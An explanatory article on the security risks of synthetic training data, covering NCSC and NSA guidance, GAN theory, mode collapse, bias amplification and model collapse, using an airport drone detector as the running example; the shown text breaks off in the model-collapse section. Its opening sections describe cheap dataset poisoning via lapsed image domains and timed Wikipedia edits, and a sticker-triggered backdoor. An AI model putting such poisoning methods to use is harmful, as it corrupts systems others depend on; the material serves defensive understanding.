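# Risks of synthetic data for secure machine learning

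## What the security guidance says about synthetic data

Synthetic data is produced by a generative model, a simulator or the transformation of existing records, rather than recorded directly from the world. Machine learning developers use it when real examples are rare, expensive to label or too sensitive to share. Security agencies are also interested in it because developers who make their own data do not have to accept it from outsiders, who could tamper with it.

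A machine learning model learns the rules it follows from its training data, a set of examples that usually have labels. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's technical authority on cyber security, concluded in its *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) that whoever creates and labels the data therefore directly influences how the model behaves. Because collecting and labelling data is expensive, practitioners often use datasets that others have put together, which gives an attacker a way to influence the model.

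Poisoning a dataset can be cheap. *AI Data Security* (2025), by the US National Security Agency and five partner agencies, explains that some large image collections only link to pictures on other people's websites. When the owner of one of those sites lets the domain lapse, anyone can buy it and put different pictures at the same address, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the new ones. The agencies say that enough control for effective poisoning costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for one collection, COYO-700M. Wikipedia is vulnerable because it releases snapshots at known times, so an attacker can make edits just before a snapshot, leaving no time for anyone to correct them. The agencies cite an estimate that this could poison up to 6.5% of the encyclopedia.

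Suppose an airport wants a camera system that spots small drones near its runway. Drones rarely fly there, so perhaps one picture in 500 in the airport's archive shows a drone, and nearly all of those show a clear sky. How often each kind of example occurs in the archive is called its distribution.

NCSC's *Machine learning principles*, the revised edition of the 2022 guidance, sorts the attacks this detector could face into poisoning, evasion and privacy attacks. In a poisoning attack, someone plants or alters training data so that the model misbehaves. For example, a labeller might mark a few hundred drones as birds. A subtler version plants a trigger, a pattern that switches on a hidden behaviour called a backdoor. If every training picture of a drone with a yellow sticker is labelled "bird", the finished detector finds ordinary drones but misses any drone with the sticker. An evasion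 attack changes the input instead of the training data, as when someone paints a drone in a pattern that the finished detector fails to recognise. In a privacy attack, someone queries the model until its answers reveal something about the training data, such as whether it included a photograph of a restricted hangar.

Replacing untrusted data with synthetic data is mainly an answer to poisoning. It does nothing to stop people painting drones.

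### Three ways to make the missing pictures

Suppose the airport has 200 real photographs of drones. It could train a generative model on them, which would learn their distribution and then produce similar new pictures. The only type NCSC names is the generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator learns to produce samples that a second network cannot tell from real ones. A year before NCSC's guidance, *Exploring Synthetic Data for Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Systems* (Deng, 2023), a primer for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, also described diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise step by step, and reported that they had already largely displaced GANs.

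The airport could instead use a game engine, software that renders images of 3D scenes. A developer builds a runway, a sky and a drone, then moves the camera and the sun around. The software can label every pixel of the drone automatically because it placed the drone, and the developer needs no photograph of a real one. Simulation is attractive when the event is rare. Deng's example is a system that looks for people standing on their roofs to escape a flood, for which very little real data exists.

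It could instead transform the 200 photographs it already has by flipping, rotating, cropping or darkening each one, which is called augmentation. Each transformed photograph keeps its label, because a mirror image of a drone still shows a drone.

Generative models and augmentation both start from real records, while a game engine starts mostly from what the developer knows or believes about drones, runways and light. An attacker's way in therefore depends on the method. If the 200 photographs are poisoned, the poison can pass into whatever the airport derives from them. With a rendered scene, the outside supplier to worry about is more likely the one who sold the 3D models.

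### NCSC's advice in 2022 and 2024

In its 2022 principle on securing the supply chain, NCSC advised developers who cannot get data from secure and trusted sources to consider synthetic data or limited data (methods that work with few examples) before gathering any from untrusted sources. Untrusted data is the last option because defences against poisoned examples are weak. Techniques for finding such examples exist, such as clustering, which groups similar examples so that odd ones stand out, but they have mostly been tested in academic settings and NCSC would not confidently recommend them.

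Along with the suggestion, the guidance gives a one-sentence warning about three limits. The problems it lists are GANs "amplifying and recreating statistical distributions in the original data", game engines "introducing specific characteristics ...", and augmentations "being limited to manipulating only the original dataset".

NCSC announced the revised edition on 22 May 2024, according to a news item, DataGuidance's *UK* (2024). The revised edition keeps the suggestion and the three limits but changes some of the wording, and those changes matter more than they appear to.

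NCSC shortened its line on game engines to "introducing specific characteristics". In the longer version, NCSC made the testable claim that images from one engine have oddities found neither in the real world nor in images from any other engine. If that is right, a developer could dilute the oddities by mixing images from several engines. The shorter version could refer to almost anything. NCSC also changed what the whole list of limits applies to, from techniques for generating synthetic data in 2022 to techniques for training on limited data in 2024, including the use of synthetic data.

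The 2024 supply-chain principle also omits an earlier remark about validating synthetic data. In 2022 the NCSC asked developers to validate and verify their datasets, since this catches honest mistakes and biases as well as deliberate poisoning, and added that the same holds "even with synthetic datasets". The 2024 principle's goals still include validating and verifying the supply chain in general. The omission looks like editing rather than a change of mind, but someone who reads only the current edition could easily conclude that data made in-house needs no checking.

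Neither edition explains why the limits arise or quantifies any of them. In the line about GANs, for example, NCSC gives no guidance on whether to expect a generator to recreate a distribution or amplify it. If one in ten of the airport's drone photographs shows fog, a generator that recreates the distribution will also put fog in one picture in ten, so the airport's shortage of fog will carry over. A generator that amplifies the common cases might put fog in only one in thirty, which would make the shortage worse.

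The principles cover the whole life of a system in about forty pages, and NCSC says they are not a comprehensive framework or a checklist. For detail, it refers readers to the UK defence science laboratory's handbook on machine learning with limited data. Since 2024, it has also referred them to an explainer by the Alan Turing Institute and the Royal Society.

The preference for synthetic over untrusted data has some independent support. Deng considers synthetic data less prone to poisoning than real data, which often comes from distant or uncontrolled environments, but accepts that an attacker can still poison it by slipping a few malicious samples into the set or slightly altering generated images. The comparison is plausible, but it is a judgement not based on measurement.

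### Other official guidance in 2025 and 2026

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025), a voluntary set of thirteen principles, has no provision on synthetic data. Its closest provision covers public training data, which might contain poisoned data that nobody discovers until after training, if at all. Developers must document how they obtained public training data, and should record at least its source and the date and time they collected it. If a poisoning attack is later reported, they can then check whether they hold the affected data. Similar records would suit synthetic data, listing the engine, its version and the original photographs.

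The government intended the Code as the basis for a global standard from ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute. ETSI published *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* as a technical specification in April 2025 and as a European Standard, EN 304 223, that December. In its January 2026 announcement, ETSI lists data poisoning among the risks that call for new defences.

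The NCSC and the NSA co-wrote guidance on AI data security, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency announced on 22 May 2025 in *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025). The guidance does not address synthetic data directly, but several of its recommendations concern similar techniques. To protect privacy, the NSA and its partners recommend masking, which replaces sensitive values with invented but realistic ones that keep the dataset's distribution. They advise developers to store every permanently augmented copy as a new entry and record the changes. They also recommend defending against poisoning with augmentation, adding enough variations of existing samples to "outnumber" the poisoned ones so that the model forgets them.

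The agencies limit that last piece of advice to cases with few poisoned samples, and note that it cannot repair a model after training. Augmentation also may not reduce the proportion of poisoned data. If 10 pictures in 1,000 are poisoned and the developer turns every picture into five, the new set has 50 poisoned pictures in 5,000, which is still 1%. Augmentation dilutes the poison only if the developer starts from pictures known to be clean, or if the transformation happens to damage the trigger.

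### Why the test has to use real data

Whichever method the airport chooses, it has to test the detector on real photographs before relying on it. Synthetic data differs from the real world in small ways, which Deng calls the "reality gap" (more commonly called the domain gap). Deng warns that sophisticated models often learn to exploit these differences.

Suppose the airport trains its detector on 20,000 rendered pictures and tests it on another 2,000 from the same engine, which draws the edges of drones slightly too sharp. The detector may learn to look for the sharp edges, since they make the training pictures easy to label correctly. It would then score very well on the test pictures, which have the same sharp edges, although real drones do not. The sharp edge is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in use. Extra renders from that engine will not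 expose it, however many are added.

The same point in symbols: let $Q$ be the distribution of the synthetic pictures with their labels, $P$ that of the real ones, and $R_Q$ and $R_P$ the detector's error rates on each. The airport cares about $R_P$, and a synthetic test set estimates only $R_Q$. Probability theory does tie the two together,

$$|R_P - R_Q| \le TV(P,Q),$$

where $TV$, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that $P$ and $Q$ give to any one event. But if some small sign always separates a render from a photograph, this distance is 1, and the inequality permits any gap at all. Estimating the distance would take real pictures anyway.

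Deng describes a US Army Research Laboratory experiment that exposed this sort of mismatch. A classifier trained on ground-level pictures did badly on images taken from directly above the subject, and improved as the camera moved away and the view became more like one from the ground. The researchers suggested the difference in viewpoint as one possible reason. The mismatch was in camera angle rather than rendering, but a test set of ground-level pictures would have hidden it just as well. Such a gap is not inevitable. Deng also cites a 2021 study by Kannan in which a predictor trained on a synthetic copy of an air-quality dataset did better than one trained on the original, possibly because the copy filled in readings missing due to a failed sensor. However, a single table of sensor readings is much easier to imitate than a runway in fog.

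The airport has few real examples of the rare object, and its 200 photographs may be more useful for testing the detector than for training it. If the airport holds back 50 for testing and the detector finds the drone in 90% of them, the 95% margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way. With all 200, it falls to about 4. These photographs also have to come from a trusted source, but a person can look through all 200 in an afternoon.

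A good test score would not rule out a backdoor, because a detector that ignores drones with a yellow sticker performs normally on every photograph without the sticker.

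## How a GAN copies the distribution of its training data

The NCSC warns that GANs both recreate and amplify the distribution of the original data. Recreating it is the purpose of a GAN. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie et al., 2014) introduced the method and proved that, under ideal conditions, the generator's output has exactly the same distribution as the training data. These conditions are never met in practice, and for years GANs usually produced pictures that looked convincing but varied much less than real ones.

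### The training game

A GAN consists of two neural networks. The generator, $G$, turns a list of random numbers, $z$, into a picture, $G(z)$. Different random numbers give different pictures, and the distribution of these pictures is called $p_g$. The discriminator, $D$, takes a picture, $x$, and estimates the probability that it came from the training data rather than the generator.

Suppose the airport trains a GAN on its 200 drone photographs. Each round of training has three steps:

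1. The training program picks a small batch of real photographs and runs the generator to make an equal number of new pictures.
2. It adjusts the discriminator slightly, so that $D$ gives higher numbers to the real photographs and lower numbers to the generated ones.
3. It makes another batch of generated pictures and adjusts the generator slightly, so that $D$ gives them higher numbers.

The program repeats this many thousands of times. The generator never receives a photograph as input. Its only information about the archive is a signal, passed back through the discriminator, about which small changes would make its pictures score higher.

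Goodfellow and colleagues wrote the game as a single formula:

$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_{data}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z \sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $p_{data}$ is the distribution of the training data, $p_z$ is the distribution of the random numbers, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average. The first term is highest when the discriminator gives real photographs a number near 1, and the second is highest when it gives generated pictures a number near 0. Training the discriminator raises $V$, and training the generator lowers it.

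The formula needs one change in practice. Early in training, the generated pictures are so poor that $D$ classifies nearly all of them as fake, and $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is then almost flat, which gives the generator hardly any training signal. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested training the generator to maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead, which has the same end point but gives a much stronger signal at the start.

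### Why the ideal result is a copy

Hold the generator fixed for a moment. A given picture $x$ contributes $p_{data}(x)\log D(x) + p_g(x)\log(1 - D(x))$ to the formula. An expression of the form $a \log y + b \log(1-y)$ is highest at $y = a/(a+b)$, so the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{data}(x)}{p_{data}(x) + p_g(x)}.$$

Suppose the generator puts fog in one picture in thirty, the archive has it in one in ten, and the two sets are otherwise identical. The best discriminator gives a foggy picture a score of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.033), or 0.75, and a clear one about 0.48. The generator can therefore improve its score by making more foggy pictures, until fog appears in one generated picture in ten. Every picture then scores 0.5, and the generator can't improve its score any further.

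The same holds for every other feature. Putting $D^*$ back into the formula gives

$$V(D^*,G) = -\log 4 + 2\,JSD(p_{data}, p_g),$$

where $JSD$, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how far apart two distributions are and is zero only when they are identical. The lowest possible value is therefore $-\log 4$, about −1.39, and the generator reaches it only when $p_g = p_{data}$.

This formula compares the generator only with the training data, so a perfect GAN reproduces whatever is wrong with that data. If the archive has no pictures of drones in snow, the 20,000 pictures that the airport generates from it won't show any either. Labelling errors carry over too. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that a developer can generate pictures of a chosen class by feeding a label to both networks. If 5% of the "bird" photographs actually show drones, 5% of the "bird" pictures from a perfect GAN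 will show drones too.

Their proof also assumes an unlimited supply of samples from $p_{data}$, but the airport trains its GAN repeatedly on the same 200 photographs. Taken literally, the proof implies that the best possible generator for those photographs reproduces each one with probability 1/200. When a GAN produces new pictures, it is partly because its networks are too limited to reach that optimum.

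### What a limited discriminator misses

The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity and a discriminator that reaches its best setting in every round. Goodfellow and colleagues admitted that real networks lack these guarantees, and relied on how well similar networks worked in practice. In *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, a survey of attempts to fix the method, Padala and Gujar (2018) add that the proof does not establish how much capacity is enough or whether training will ever finish.

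*Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)* (Arora, Ge and colleagues, 2017) shows that a generator can miss most of the true distribution without being detected when the discriminator has a limited number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network. Suppose a generator produced only a fixed collection of pictures, picked at random from the true distribution. If the collection were large enough, no discriminator of that size could distinguish it from the full distribution by more than a small margin. A discriminator of limited size can compute only a limited range of averages over pictures, and a large random collection has nearly the same averages as the full distribution. Opinion polls work for a similar reason. A poll of a thousand people leaves out almost everyone in the country, but on any short list of questions its averages come out close to the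 national ones.

*Do GANs actually learn the distribution?* (Arora and Zhang, 2017) gives the size of that collection. With a discriminator of size $n$, the objective can be within $\varepsilon$ of its best value even though the generator covers only about $n \log n / \varepsilon^2$ images. For a million parameters and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.1, this is about 1.4 billion images, ignoring a constant that the proof leaves unspecified. That is far more than the airport will ever need, so the theorem alone does not predict a noticeable shortage. It does show that a good value of the objective is not evidence of variety. More training photographs would not raise this limit, because it comes from the discriminator's size.

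Even with a perfect discriminator, the training objective would change very little if the generator stopped producing a rare kind of picture. If the airport's generator dropped fog completely and got everything else right, the ideal objective would rise from −1.39 to −1.31. If it dropped something that appears in one photograph in 500, the objective would rise by 0.0014, which would be very hard to notice among the normal fluctuations of training.

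This failure is called mode collapse. A mode is a peak in the distribution, roughly one kind of picture, and a generator has collapsed when it fails to produce some of the kinds in its training data. Goodfellow and colleagues had already warned of a "Helvetica scenario", in which too many different random inputs lead to the same picture. They expected it when a developer trains the generator too long without updating the discriminator.

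Memorising is a different fault from collapse. A generator that has memorised the airport's archive outputs the 200 photographs themselves, possibly in the right proportions, including the foggy ones, whereas a collapsed generator might produce only 50 different pictures, none of them in the archive. Comparing the output with the training photographs would catch memorising, which is mainly a privacy problem, but would miss collapse.

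The theorem shows that low-variety solutions exist, but not that training ends up in one. In *Approximability of Discriminators Implies Diversity in GANs*, Bai (2018) answered that a GAN can in principle learn the full distribution from a manageable number of examples if its discriminator is especially good at telling apart the distributions its particular generator can produce. Experiments were needed to find out whether the GANs people actually used had collapsed.

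### Counting pictures with the birthday test

Arora and Zhang used the birthday paradox to estimate how many different faces a generator can produce. Nobody can count them by looking through hundreds of thousands of pictures, and a small change of lighting or pose can cause errors in software that compares pictures. In a room of 23 people, two are more likely than not to share a birthday, although there are 365 possible days. In general, repeats become likely once the size of the group approaches the square root of the number of possibilities. If a batch of $s$ generated pictures has an even chance of containing a duplicate, the generator can probably produce no more than about $s^2$ distinct pictures.

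Generated pictures are never identical in every pixel, so Arora and Zhang looked for near-duplicates. Software picked out the 20 most similar pairs in each batch, and a person then judged whether any of them were duplicates. A better measure of similarity could only have found more duplicates.

The first tests used GANs trained on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 photographs of about 11,000 celebrities. With DCGAN, a widely used early design, a batch of about 400 faces contained a duplicate at least half the time, and a batch of 640 did so 90% of the time. The square of 400 is 160,000, so DCGAN could produce at most about 160,000 distinct faces, fewer than the number of photographs it was trained on. The square is a generous estimate. In a group of 23 people, there is about an even chance that two share a birthday, but 23 squared is 529, not 365. If every face were equally likely, an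 even chance of a duplicate in a batch of 400 would imply about 115,000 distinct faces. The duplicated faces did not match their nearest training photographs, so memorising does not explain the result.

ALI, a design that adds a network that turns pictures back into random inputs, did better. Duplicates became likely only in batches of about 1,000, which implies about a million distinct faces. This is five times the size of the training set but still small for human faces. Arora and Zhang remark that most people know several thousand others, and the only doubles among them are twins. *Do GANs learn the distribution?*, a later version of the work, proved that ALI's objective cannot prevent serious mode collapse either.

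Arora and Zhang also trained a series of DCGANs with increasingly large discriminators, keeping everything else the same. The variety of the DCGANs' output rose almost in proportion to the discriminator's size before levelling off, which fits the theory, although Arora and Zhang call the test crude.

The results were more uneven on CIFAR-10, which has 60,000 tiny pictures divided equally among ten classes. Arora and Zhang tested each class separately, using a Stacked GAN, which made the most realistic CIFAR-10 pictures of any model at the time.

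| Class | Batch size with an even chance of a duplicate | Implied number of distinct pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane, bird, deer, ship | 500 | 250,000 |
| Dog | 300 | 90,000 |
| Horse | 200 | 40,000 |
| Cat, truck | 100 | 10,000 |
| Automobile, frog | 50 | 2,500 |

CIFAR-10 contains 6,000 real pictures of cars. A developer who replaced them with generated pictures would have less variety, no matter how many the GAN produced. The generated ships were a hundred times more varied than the generated cars, and a shortage of training data cannot explain the difference because every class had the same number of real pictures.

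The test can badly underestimate the number of distinct pictures when some are much more likely than others. Suppose a generator makes one picture 10% of the time and otherwise never repeats itself. A batch of 20 will contain that picture at least twice about 60% of the time, so the test would give an estimate of roughly 400 distinct pictures when the true number has no practical limit. Arora and Zhang acknowledge this, but argue that such a lopsided generator is faulty anyway. Their argument is fair for celebrity portraits but less fair for an airport whose fixed camera photographs the same empty runway all day, because a faithful generator would also repeat that picture. Running the same test on real photographs would show how many duplicates to expect.

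The test also fails when the generated images are poor. When Arora and Zhang applied it to a DCGAN trained on three million photographs of bedrooms, the closest pairs were corrupted images with the same noise pattern, which appeared in 43 of 900 samples. Once they excluded those images, even the most similar pairs did not look alike, so the test gave no clear answer.

### Training a classifier only on GAN pictures

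A developer cannot tell from a count of distinct pictures whether they are useful as training data. Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) tested this directly in *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*. They used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. They replaced every training photograph with a picture of the same class generated by BigGAN-deep, then one of the best GANs. They trained a standard classifier on the generated pictures alone and tested it on real photographs.

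The classifier's first guess was right 42.65% of the time, compared with 73.09% for one trained on real photographs. Counting an answer as correct if the right class was among the top five guesses, the figures were 65.92% and 91.47%. (These are relative losses of 41.6% and 27.9%, which the paper's abstract gives the wrong way round.)

Accuracy fell in nearly every class but rose slightly in six, including red foxes and strawberries. It was 0% for hot-air balloons, paddlewheels, pencil sharpeners and spatulas.

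The standard quality measures of the time did not reveal this problem. One of them, the Fréchet inception distance (FID), compares summary statistics of real and generated pictures, and lower is better. BigGAN-deep scored 11.78, much better than the 38.05 for VQ-VAE-2, a generator that is not a GAN. But a classifier trained on VQ-VAE-2's pictures was right on its first guess 54.83% of the time and identified at least some pictures correctly in every class.

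In principle, either unrealistic details or missing variety could have caused the losses. Another experiment by Ravuri and Vinyals helps to show which did. BigGAN-deep has a setting, called truncation, that replaces extreme random inputs with more typical ones, so that the pictures look better but vary less. At the tightest setting, the pictures had an Inception Score of 339, compared with 332 for real photographs. This score is higher when a recognition network can classify pictures confidently. Yet a classifier trained on these pictures was right only 5.11% of the time. Since accuracy collapsed while the individual pictures improved, lack of variety is the likelier cause of the losses.

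On CIFAR-10, GANs did better than one other kind of model. Classifiers trained on the output of two GANs reached 71.87% and 76.35% accuracy, compared with 64.02% for PixelCNN, a non-GAN model that builds a picture pixel by pixel, and 92.58% for real pictures. Ravuri and Vinyals point out that a generator that had memorised the training set would score exactly as well as the real data, so a high score also has to come with a check for copying.

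### Newer GANs and the move to diffusion models

All these experiments used GANs from 2018 or earlier, and GANs and their competitors have improved since. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) introduced R3GAN, a redesigned GAN. They trace mode collapse to the original objective, which scores real and generated pictures separately. If a single boundary divides all the real pictures from all the generated ones, the generator can do well by moving all its pictures just across it, wherever that is easiest. R3GAN scores each generated picture relative to a real one, which keeps a boundary near every real picture. Two penalties also stop the discriminator's output from changing too steeply around real and generated pictures. In their small test model, training broke down early when they used only the penalty around real pictures.

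Huang and colleagues measured the effect on StackedMNIST, which combines handwritten digits in threes to give 1,000 kinds of picture. With both penalties, a GAN trained on the original objective produced 693 of the 1,000 kinds, and one trained on the new objective produced all of them. In their comparison of complete models, DCGAN produced 99 kinds and StyleGAN2, a popular GAN from 2019, produced 940. However, the 1,000 kinds are all equally common, so the test does not show whether R3GAN would reproduce something that appears in one photograph in 500. The limit that Arora and colleagues found presumably still applies, since comparing pictures in pairs does not make the discriminator larger.

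On 64×64-pixel ImageNet images, R3GAN's recall was 0.59. Recall is roughly the share of real images that resemble something the generator can make. BigGAN-deep scored 0.48 and many diffusion models about 0.63, so R3GAN closed most of the gap between them. Huang and colleagues had not yet tested R3GAN on larger ImageNet images or on generating images from text.

By then diffusion models had overtaken GANs. *Vision-centric generative AI models* (2026), a review of the field, dates the change to a 2020 design that was more stable to train than a GAN and easier to scale up, and that soon led to better quality and variety. A diffusion model learns by removing noise added to real pictures, so every training picture, however unusual, enters the calculation directly.

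Huang and colleagues classify diffusion models as likelihood-based models, which learn by making the training data as probable as possible. Padala and Gujar explain that this approach discourages gaps because the penalty for missing a kind of picture grows without limit as the model's probability of producing it approaches zero. Under the ideal GAN objective, the penalty for dropping all the airport's fog would be less than 0.08.

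Covering more of the training data does not correct its faults. A diffusion model's ideal result is also $p_g = p_{data}$, so a model with better coverage copies the data's skews and errors more faithfully. Developers should therefore apply the NCSC's warning about recreating a distribution to any generative model.

GANs still have one clear advantage, speed. R3GAN makes a picture in a single pass through its network, while the standard diffusion models in Huang and colleagues' comparisons need 35 to 1,000. Some compressed diffusion models now need only one or two passes, so the advantage is shrinking. *Artificial Intelligence and Modeling & Simulation* (2026), an overview of AI methods for simulation researchers, still describes GANs as widely used and, for some tasks, preferable.

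In a recent example from medical imaging, *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN to generate time-lapse images of embryos. Real images are scarce in this field, as they are at the airport. There is less evidence from security. The bibliography of *Generative AI and Federated Learning for Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) lists surveys of GANs for detecting network intrusions and for adding examples to rare classes of data. These surveys suggest continuing research interest but don't show how many working systems depend on GANs. The bibliography also lists a 2026 paper on using diffusion models to generate network traffic that deceives intrusion detectors.

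## How a generator makes common cases more common

If one in ten of the airport's photographs shows fog, a perfect GAN will put fog in one in ten of its pictures. The NCSC also warns of amplification, in which a feature is more common in the generated data than in the training data. If clear skies make up a larger share of the generated pictures, other conditions must make up a smaller share.

Discussions of biased generators often run three different effects together:

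- Copying. The generator reproduces a skew that its training data already had. The shares stay the same, although a developer who makes 20,000 pictures from 200 photographs now has 18,000 clear skies instead of 180.
- Amplification in one round. The output is more skewed than the training data, either because training missed part of the smaller group or because the developer's settings favour typical pictures.
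- Drift over repeated rounds. A developer trains a second generator on the output of the first, a third on the output of the second, and so on. A group can then disappear even if every generator copies its own training data without bias.

If someone has labelled the smaller group, a developer can correct a skew copied from the training data by generating more pictures of that group, although these will be based on the same few photographs. Otherwise, the developer needs more varied real data. Changing a setting or keeping the original photographs can often prevent the other two effects.

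### How a smaller group shrinks in one round

Mode collapse during training can make a group rarer in the generator's output. Rare kinds of picture are the easiest to lose, because dropping them barely changes the training objective. *Imperfect ImaGANation* (Jain, Olmo and colleagues, 2020) describes how the discriminator rarely receives minority pictures, so the generator, which learns only from the discriminator's feedback, gets little training in how to make them.

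A developer can also shrink a group after training has gone perfectly, by using truncation to sample only typical outputs. Suppose a program gives every picture a haziness score. Clear pictures make up 90% of the generator's output and their scores follow N(0,1), a bell curve centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. Foggy pictures make up the other 10% and follow N(3,1), the same curve centred on 3. The developer keeps only pictures that score between −2 and 2. About 95.4% of the clear pictures fall in that range, but only 15.9% of the foggy ones, so the new share of fog is

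$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.159}{0.10 \times 0.159 + 0.90 \times 0.954} \approx 0.018.$$

Fog now appears in 1.8% of the pictures, down from 10%. If the developer narrows the range to between −1 and 1, that share drops to about 0.4%.

The foggy pictures that remain are also the least foggy, and most are closer to mist. Their average score is about 1.5, whereas the average for all foggy pictures was 3. Counting the remaining pictures would therefore understate the loss.

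Truncation makes common cases more common only if the data is already skewed. If half the pictures were foggy and the developer kept a range centred midway between the foggy and clear pictures, both groups would lose the same proportion and fog would stay at 50%.

Real GANs apply truncation to the random inputs instead of the finished pictures. StyleGAN, for example, moves each input part of the way towards the average input. If an archive contains mostly clear skies, the average input produces a clear sky, so truncation makes the other pictures look more like clear skies.

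### Two studies of generated faces

Jain and colleagues looked for amplification in photographs of engineering professors, who are mostly men and mostly white. They collected 17,245 headshots from the public directories of 47 highly ranked US universities and trained several GANs on them, including DCGAN, the early design that Arora and Zhang also tested, and ProGAN, a later design meant to reduce mode collapse.

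The researchers hired 234 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk to judge whether each face had mostly masculine or feminine features, and whether the skin was white. Each person saw either real photographs or the output of a single GAN, and a majority vote decided the labels for each picture. Annotators judged 20% of the real faces to be feminine, but only 6.67% of DCGAN's. ProGAN did not significantly reduce the share of feminine faces. The share of faces judged non-white fell from 24% in the real photographs to 1.33% with DCGAN and 11.33% with ProGAN.

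These figures come from very few pictures. The percentages and p-values fit a sample of 50 real photographs and 150 from each GAN, so the 20% is 10 faces out of 50, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. In a larger check, Jain and colleagues ran a commercial face-analysis service from Microsoft on 5,000 pictures from each source:

| Source of the pictures | Share classified as female |
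|---|---|
| Real photographs | 16.5% |
| ProGAN | 14.8% |
| DCGAN | 11.8% |
| AdaGAN | 3.9% |

DCGAN still amplified the skew, but it removed less than a third of the female faces, compared with two thirds in the smaller sample. AdaGAN, another design intended to prevent mode collapse, did much worse, though its pictures were so poor that the service could not classify 11.8% of them. Jain and colleagues call ProGAN's drop of 1.7 points significant but report a p-value of 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05. A standard calculation for two samples of 5,000 gives a p-value of about 0.01, so the drop is probably real, though small.

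Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, controlled the racial balance of the training data. They drew three sets of 12,000 photographs from FairFace, a collection of faces with race labels. In the three sets, 80%, 50% and 20% of the people appeared Black, and the rest appeared white. They trained StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 for small datasets, on each set and had annotators label 1,000 of the resulting faces.

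Without truncation, all three generators reproduced each group's share of the training data to within the margin of error. So did a generator trained on FFHQ, a set of 70,000 portraits from Flickr, in which annotators judged 69% of a sample to be white and 4% Black. This doesn't rule out a small amplification. If the true share is 20%, a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of about 2.5 points, so a fall to 18% could have gone unnoticed. The controlled sets also had no group smaller than 20%, so their results may not apply to something that appears in one photograph in 500.

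Truncation made whichever group was already more common in the training data even more common in the generated faces. At level 1, the generator uses every random input as it is, while at level 0 it replaces them all with the average input and produces the same face every time. On FFHQ, the share of Black faces fell from 4% to 0% at level 0.5, while the share of white faces rose. When Maluleke and colleagues used the training set that was 80% Black, truncation increased the share of Black faces. They confirmed the pattern by running an automatic classifier on 10,000 pictures at each of eleven levels. The classifier was only 84% accurate, but the effect was large.

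DCGAN lost many more minority faces than StyleGAN2-ADA, probably because it is an older and weaker design, although no experiment has varied only the design. A shortage of data does not explain the difference, since the two studies used training sets of similar size. For a developer with a modern GAN, the truncation setting is probably a greater concern than the training.

In paired comparisons, annotators preferred faces made at truncation level 0.5 to untruncated ones 58.7% of the time. A developer who chooses the level by eye will therefore tend to choose one that removes minorities. Maluleke and colleagues suggested testing whether classifier-free guidance causes the same problem in diffusion models. This setting makes pictures fit their labels more closely but reduces their variety.

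If the foggy photographs are labelled, the airport can avoid part of the problem by choosing what proportion of foggy pictures to request from the generator. This doesn't work for unlabelled features, such as a trigger planted by an attacker, so the share of pictures containing the trigger can change without anyone intending it.

### Random drift over repeated rounds

Now suppose the airport has an ideal generator with no mode collapse and no truncation. In each round, the airport takes 100 pictures from the current generator and trains a new one that reproduces the share of each kind of picture exactly. The first 100 pictures will contain 10 foggy ones on average, but could easily contain 7 or 13. If they contain 7, the next generator puts fog in 7% of its pictures, so the next 100 will contain 7 foggy ones on average, with no tendency to return to 10.

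Let $p_t$ be the share of fog after $t$ rounds and $N$ the number of pictures in each round. A useful measure of variety is $p_t(1-p_t)$, which is largest for an even split and zero when only one kind of picture is left. Sampling gives the new share a variance of $p_t(1-p_t)/N$, and this variance comes straight out of the expected variety, so each round multiplies the expected variety by $1 - 1/N$:

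$$\mathbb{E}[p_t(1-p_t)] = p_0(1-p_0)\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^t.$$

With a starting share of 10% and 100 pictures per round, it falls from 0.09 to about 0.033 after 100 rounds.

The expected share of fog is still 10% after 100 rounds, but this average is misleading. If the airport repeated the whole process many times, fog would have vanished by then in roughly 78% of the attempts and would average nearly half of the pictures in the rest. Once fog vanishes, it never returns, because no later generator has a foggy picture to learn from.

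Rarer features disappear much sooner. A feature that appears in one picture in 500 has an 82% chance of being absent from the first batch of 100.

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov et al., 2024) proves that a process like this must end with only one kind of outcome, and that each kind's chance of taking over equals its original share. Clear skies would therefore have a 90% chance of taking over, and fog a 10% chance. Drift usually favours the majority, while truncation around the average does so reliably.

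Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the expected time to total collapse grows in proportion to the number of samples. For the airport's fog, the standard formula from population genetics, which uses the same mathematics to describe how genes spread, gives about 65 rounds with 100 pictures per round and about 650 with 1,000. Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that, at the scale of all public text, people could train trillions of models before noticing anything. They add that total collapse is only the extreme outcome, and rare cases disappear earlier.

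### The dispute over model collapse

Shumailov and colleagues call this degeneration model collapse. In early collapse, a model loses rare cases. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less. Shumailov and colleagues attribute collapse mainly to the limited number of samples, but two other errors can add to it. A network may be unable to represent the distribution however much data it has, and training may not find the best version of the network.

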